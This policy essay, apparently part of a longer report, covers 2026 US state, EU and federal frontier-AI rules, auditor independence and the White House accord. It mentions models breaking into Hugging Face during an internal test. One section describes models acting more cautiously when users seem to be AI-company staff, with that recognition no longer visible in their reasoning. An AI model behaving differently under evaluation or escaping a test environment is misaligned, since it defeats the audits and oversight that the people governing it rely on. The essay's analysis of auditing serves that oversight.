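*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California has to make early on. They write that the law lets companies design their own precautions, since companies hold much of the expertise, while public bodies verify what the companies claim. The law is mainly supposed to produce evidence for later policy. They warn that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, but also that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. Since the report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser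 to OpenAI.

Outsiders can check whether a company followed its framework only if the framework is detailed enough, but SB 53 gives no agency clear power to require that detail. The Office of Emergency Services handles reports, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. The attorney general, however, can choose which cases to bring. The attorney general could sue companies whose frameworks describe almost nothing, and not sue a company that misses a precise deadline by three days and discloses it. If the attorney general announced this policy in advance, companies would risk less by writing precise rules.

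### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The amended act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

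The most important difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make rules as well as enforce the act. It could presumably use this power to require more detail in frameworks, which no California agency clearly has the power to do. The department knows how to examine a company's internal controls from supervising banks and insurers, but frontier AI is new to it.

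Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither California nor New York imposes this duty. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards", so an auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows a weak framework.

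The audits could make the wording of companies' policies more precise or more cautious. An auditor can't confirm that a company tests "as appropriate" without first deciding what that means, and may press the company to write it down. But a company that expects an audit every year also has more reason to promise only what it is sure to do. The effect will depend largely on whether auditors refuse to certify promises they can't test.

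Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The first description is more accurate for the basic duties. A company that operates nationwide can write one framework for all three states, but it must satisfy different enforcers, one of which can add its own rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign approaches, warns that seemingly small differences in definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

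The European Union sets stricter requirements for the framework itself. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. They must also write criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for such evaluators and found none.

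Unlike the Code, SB 53 doesn't use the word "measurable". Google signed the Code but still publicly describes its critical level for cyberattacks as "sufficient uplift". Either Google has given the regulator a more exact description, or it interprets "measurable" loosely. Outsiders may never learn which, because the Code requires companies to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but lets them publish only a summary.

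The Code also leaves companies to write their own tiers and criteria, and a company can formally meet the Code's requirements without being safe. METR (2025) published a sample policy, drawn mainly from the Code, for companies to adapt, but warned that it did not believe the sample was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

In early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties had begun:

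| Law | In force now | Still to come | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frameworks, reports on new models and incidents, whistleblower protection | First annual state reports, from January 2027 | Attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No duties yet | The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Department of Financial Services |
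| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No duties yet | Disclosures to the state and whistleblower protection on January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney general |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Older models have until August 2027 | European Commission, from August 2026 under the act's timetable, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

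European fines could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which is 300 times the most that California can seek for a single violation.

### If the government set the levels

The American state laws all let a company choose a weak standard and then meet it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments over the past two years. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They also urged Congress to let states exceed those standards.

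The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill at least begins to describe how much protection is enough, so the claim that no proposal addresses adequacy may be too broad.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned outline for federal action published in November, is more ambitious. It would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would together write the hazard scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

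Under the outline, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check the safeguards while the companies build each model. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the outline adds mandatory independent testing and possible liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs.

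This would largely remove the reward for vague promises, because companies would no longer write the standard they have to meet. They also could no longer decide for themselves what their rules mean, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Examiners could check many of the claims about Astra that outsiders had to take on trust, such as whether OpenAI really paused a training run.

The scale is hard to write. The outline uses the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories as templates. Nuclear material is easier to classify than pathogens because inspectors can measure how much of it a facility holds. Nobody can measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack that directly, and test results vary with how testers elicit the ability. Biosafety levels are a closer comparison, since experts assign them by judging how a pathogen spreads and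 how badly it harms people. But a pathogen usually changes much less in a year than the best AI models do.

Six months is therefore very little time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. It found that the blueprint's main requirements depend on evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to create. Federal agencies would need most of these too, along with many examiners, since METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on essentially one question.

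None of this justifies leaving the scale to the companies, which face the same gaps in the science and have a financial interest in how they fill them. The agencies could start with a rough scale and revise it often, as long as they publish each revision before applying it. They would also have to decide how to classify a model when tests can't rule out a higher level. Anthropic has handled such cases inconsistently, and the outline doesn't address them.

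## Plans for outside auditors

Congress has not created federal examiners for AI companies, and most of the plans that researchers, companies and the White House made in 2026 rely on private auditors. The most detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came out in January. Many of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that might get some of the auditing work, so they have a stake in the plan as well as relevant experience.

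Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see AI companies' confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as accountants do with a company's finances. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and outsiders often need experts to interpret the rest.

They define an audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards include the company's own policies, regulations and the industry's best practices. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its policy and still criticize the policy, which a purely procedural review can't do.

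Audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, which most frontier safety policies leave out. Auditors would also look at the whole company, including its hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's models did so six months later, when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

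### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader could conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly one system and relies heavily on what the company provides | The system has the stated properties, if the company's information is accurate | Yes. It was the best current practice |
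| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The claim is consistent with internal evidence, unless the company has seriously deceived the auditor | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and verifies more claims directly | Little depends on the company's word, though serious deception remains possible | No |
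| AAL-4 | Investigates deeply enough to detect deliberate deception | The claim holds even if the company tried to mislead the auditor | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for those closest to the state of the art. METR's access for its November review of Anthropic resembled AAL-2, but METR studied only one threshold and did not test the unreleased models itself.

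Auditors need more access as the level and scope of an audit increase. This access can include a model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It could also have an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share. The second method is riskier because the auditor has to trust the summary, and using the company's own model to write it would be problematic.

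### Auditing a claim about a threshold

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below its critical level for cyberattacks, partly because the model completed none of 13 simulated attacks. At AAL-1, an auditor checking this conclusion might test the model and read Google's description of its methods, but would largely have to accept that description.

At AAL-2, the auditor could start by asking Google what "sufficient uplift" means. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria, so if Google had no precise answer, the auditor could propose one, such as halving the cost of a major attack. Failing that, the auditor should report that the claim is too vague to verify.

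The auditor would then read the full logs of Google's tests, confirm that Google tested the same version it released, and check how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Google's unpublished estimates of attackers' costs would matter most, because the critical level concerns how much a model helps an attacker.

The auditor could also run more attacks, because 13 failures are too few to rule out occasional success. If the attacks were a random sample of realistic ones, the auditor would need 59 failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the model's true success rate was below 5%. The auditor could also use interviews to find out whether any of Google's experts had disagreed with the conclusion, or whether Google was using a more capable version internally.

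If all of this evidence supported Google's claim, the auditor could report that this version of the model, with these tools, fell below a stated threshold on a stated date. Readers could rely on that finding much more than on Google's own report. But Google could still have hidden a log or a better version of the model, and only an AAL-4 audit could rule that out. The finding would also stop applying if Google changed the model or gave it better tools. Brundage and colleagues want audits to list such conditions, and propose automated monitoring to detect when they no longer hold.

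The assurance level measures confidence in the finding, not whether the threshold is strict enough. For example, an AAL-4 audit could prove that a model is below a threshold that is much too high.

### How auditors could stay independent

The paper proposes several safeguards for independence:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
- Standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
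- People wait for a cooling-off period before moving between audit work and the AI industry, in either direction.
- The field urgently looks for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Companies could correct factual errors in an auditor's draft report but not influence its conclusions. They could publish a redacted version as long as their boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, got the full report.

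Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. A nonprofit would write the standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. This is probably the most important of the safeguards, because the public can't see the evidence behind a confidential audit and needs someone else to notice careless auditing.

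According to the paper, audits would also help companies by reassuring customers and insurers and by providing evidence in court that a company took reasonable care. These benefits would give companies a reason to take part voluntarily, but they would also make a lenient audit valuable. A company could use a favorable report to defend itself after an accident, even if the auditor had barely examined the system that failed.

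### Amodei's embedded evaluators

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them.

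Amodei said he wanted outside evaluators because, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball, 2026). He also wanted companies to slow the pace at which they make AI more capable, and these evaluators, working inside a company, could confirm that it was doing so. For example, they could check whether Anthropic really postponed the training run it said it had delayed in November.

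Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators would have similar access but less power. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order changes, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators can investigate and publish their findings, but the company decides how to respond.

Anthropic has since begun working with the consulting firm Accenture, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and METR. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

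Accenture is a strange choice for an independent evaluator. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its evaluators would still be criticizing an important supplier that pays for their work. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet.

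### Capture, redaction and a shortage of experts

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticize their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

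Auditors who work closely with a company's staff can lose their detachment, and Chiodo's own view of access makes this risk hard to avoid. He says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor who stays away from the staff would be more detached but would learn less. Companies could reduce the risk by rotating evaluators and having colleagues who never work on site review the evaluators' conclusions. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show that a team on site can still criticize its host, at least in the first few months.

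The critics' second objection is to redaction. Amodei reserved the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo thinks a company that starts with such a reservation has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei replies that Anthropic is not allowed to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Edwards still expects political and commercial interests to drive redaction decisions.

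Anthropic made its terms more specific in October. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and information about how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

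These terms partly answer the objection. They restrict Anthropic more than the terms for METR's November documents, which let it remove any non-public information. But an unfavorable finding can also be proprietary, which would give Anthropic a legitimate reason to remove something it also wanted to hide. METR could object, which would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't make the finding public. An independent person with access to the full text should settle such disputes.

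Finding enough qualified people may be harder than agreeing on terms. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that nobody on it understands. METR's study of one threshold at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. At that rate, five such studies at each of six companies would take roughly 16 people a full year. That is a small number for such a rich industry, but AI companies want to hire the same people, and the auditors would have to repeat much of the work as new models came out.

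Outside auditors need good methods as well as access and staff. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### Models that notice who is asking

An auditor also has to consider whether a model behaves differently depending on who seems to be using it. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when users seemed to work at AI companies.

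This problem is especially likely to affect embedded evaluators. They use company equipment and internal tools, so a model may be unable to tell them from employees. It might then behave more carefully with them than with the public. The effect on tests of dangerous abilities is harder to predict, because caution could make a model appear less capable than it is, while longer reasoning could improve its score.

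Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model behaved naturally.

Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behavior when it has no indication that it is being watched. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this if the company lets them read records of ordinary use, with personal details removed. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems. Auditors need both samples and tests, and should run each important test under several identities, including an ordinary customer's, and publish any differences. The average effect was small, so it justifies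 widening the margin below a threshold but not discarding the tests.

The problem also shows a limit of the assurance levels, because an auditor who has ruled out deception by the company still has to consider whether the model behaved differently for the audit.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. These six companies are half of the twelve that had published a frontier safety policy by the end of 2025. Microsoft and Amazon are among the other six, which did not sign.

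*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems. This last layer is the most promising because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers responsible for the controls.

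Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. In early December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them:

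| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | To hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | To announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

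The order of these steps is odd. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will presumably use. The board committee is supposed to meet by the date the standards are due, so its first review can hardly include the results of a serious audit. The promise about the committee is also weaker than the rest, because the company only aims to hold the meeting by that date and can miss it without breaking its word.

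The accord and the December dates leave more important matters open. Each company apparently writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could approve controls at one company that would fail at another. The accord requires an auditor to assess whether the controls work, but it does not specify which models the auditor must examine or whether the assessment covers a company's decision that a model is below a threshold. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the accord does not require a company to publish its audit.

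A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Anthropic may already have met it through Accenture, and the words "or evaluator" could cover METR too. Still, the promise is an improvement for companies that have never let an outsider examine their controls, and it is easy to check. By January 1, each company should be able to name its auditor and publish the terms of the engagement. A company that refuses to do either deserves little credit for hiring an auditor.

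### A standards body without the government

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight. The body, which may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could fill the gap in standards. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The idea goes back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that the companies were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment, and that Hassabis based his idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It can fine or expel its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission,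 a federal agency, supervises it.

Without government oversight, the new body would lack an important part of that model. If the body failed a member's flagship product, the member could leave, and it is unclear who would prevent that. The three companies would also have an incentive to write standards that their own models already meet. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects more broadly to Amodei's plan. He asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is currently winning.

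A shared standard would still be better than six private ones. Outsiders could compare results across companies, and a company could no longer adjust the test to suit its next model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all argue in some form that a careful company can't hold back while its competitors do less, and a shared standard would weaken that argument. The body could gain some independence by giving experts from outside the industry a majority of votes on its standards and publishing the reasons for each decision.

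### Who can dismiss the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The plans differ in how much of this control they leave with the company:

| Plan | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard terms would limit the company's ability to shop around | Unsettled. The paper wants alternatives to payment by the company | An oversight body could revoke an auditor's accreditation |
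| Embedded evaluators: METR | Anthropic | METR's other funders, though Anthropic provides free use of its models | Presumably Anthropic, since the access is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators: Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic, alongside Accenture's own investment | Presumably Anthropic |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Presumably each company, with oversight by a board committee |
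| Industry standards body | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

METR's arrangement is the best of those already operating, because Anthropic does not control METR's income. However, Anthropic could still end METR's access. Pooled funding would solve the problem of payment, but no amount of outside funding would replace that access.

Financial auditing offers a partial solution. At an American public company, an independent committee of the board hires the auditor, sets its pay and can replace it. If the auditor leaves, the company has to disclose the departure within four business days, along with any serious disagreements it had with the auditor. The accord already calls for an independent board committee, so companies could give it the same powers over their safety auditors and promise the same disclosure.

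Only a law could prevent a company from refusing auditors altogether. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht. Amodei included auditing and embedded evaluators in the principles he proposed for legislation in November. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants standards for measurement, ways to tell the right outsiders when a model fails a safety check, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. Under the accord, a company could still release a model after an auditor found that it had crossed a threshold, but a duty to fix the problem could delay the release.
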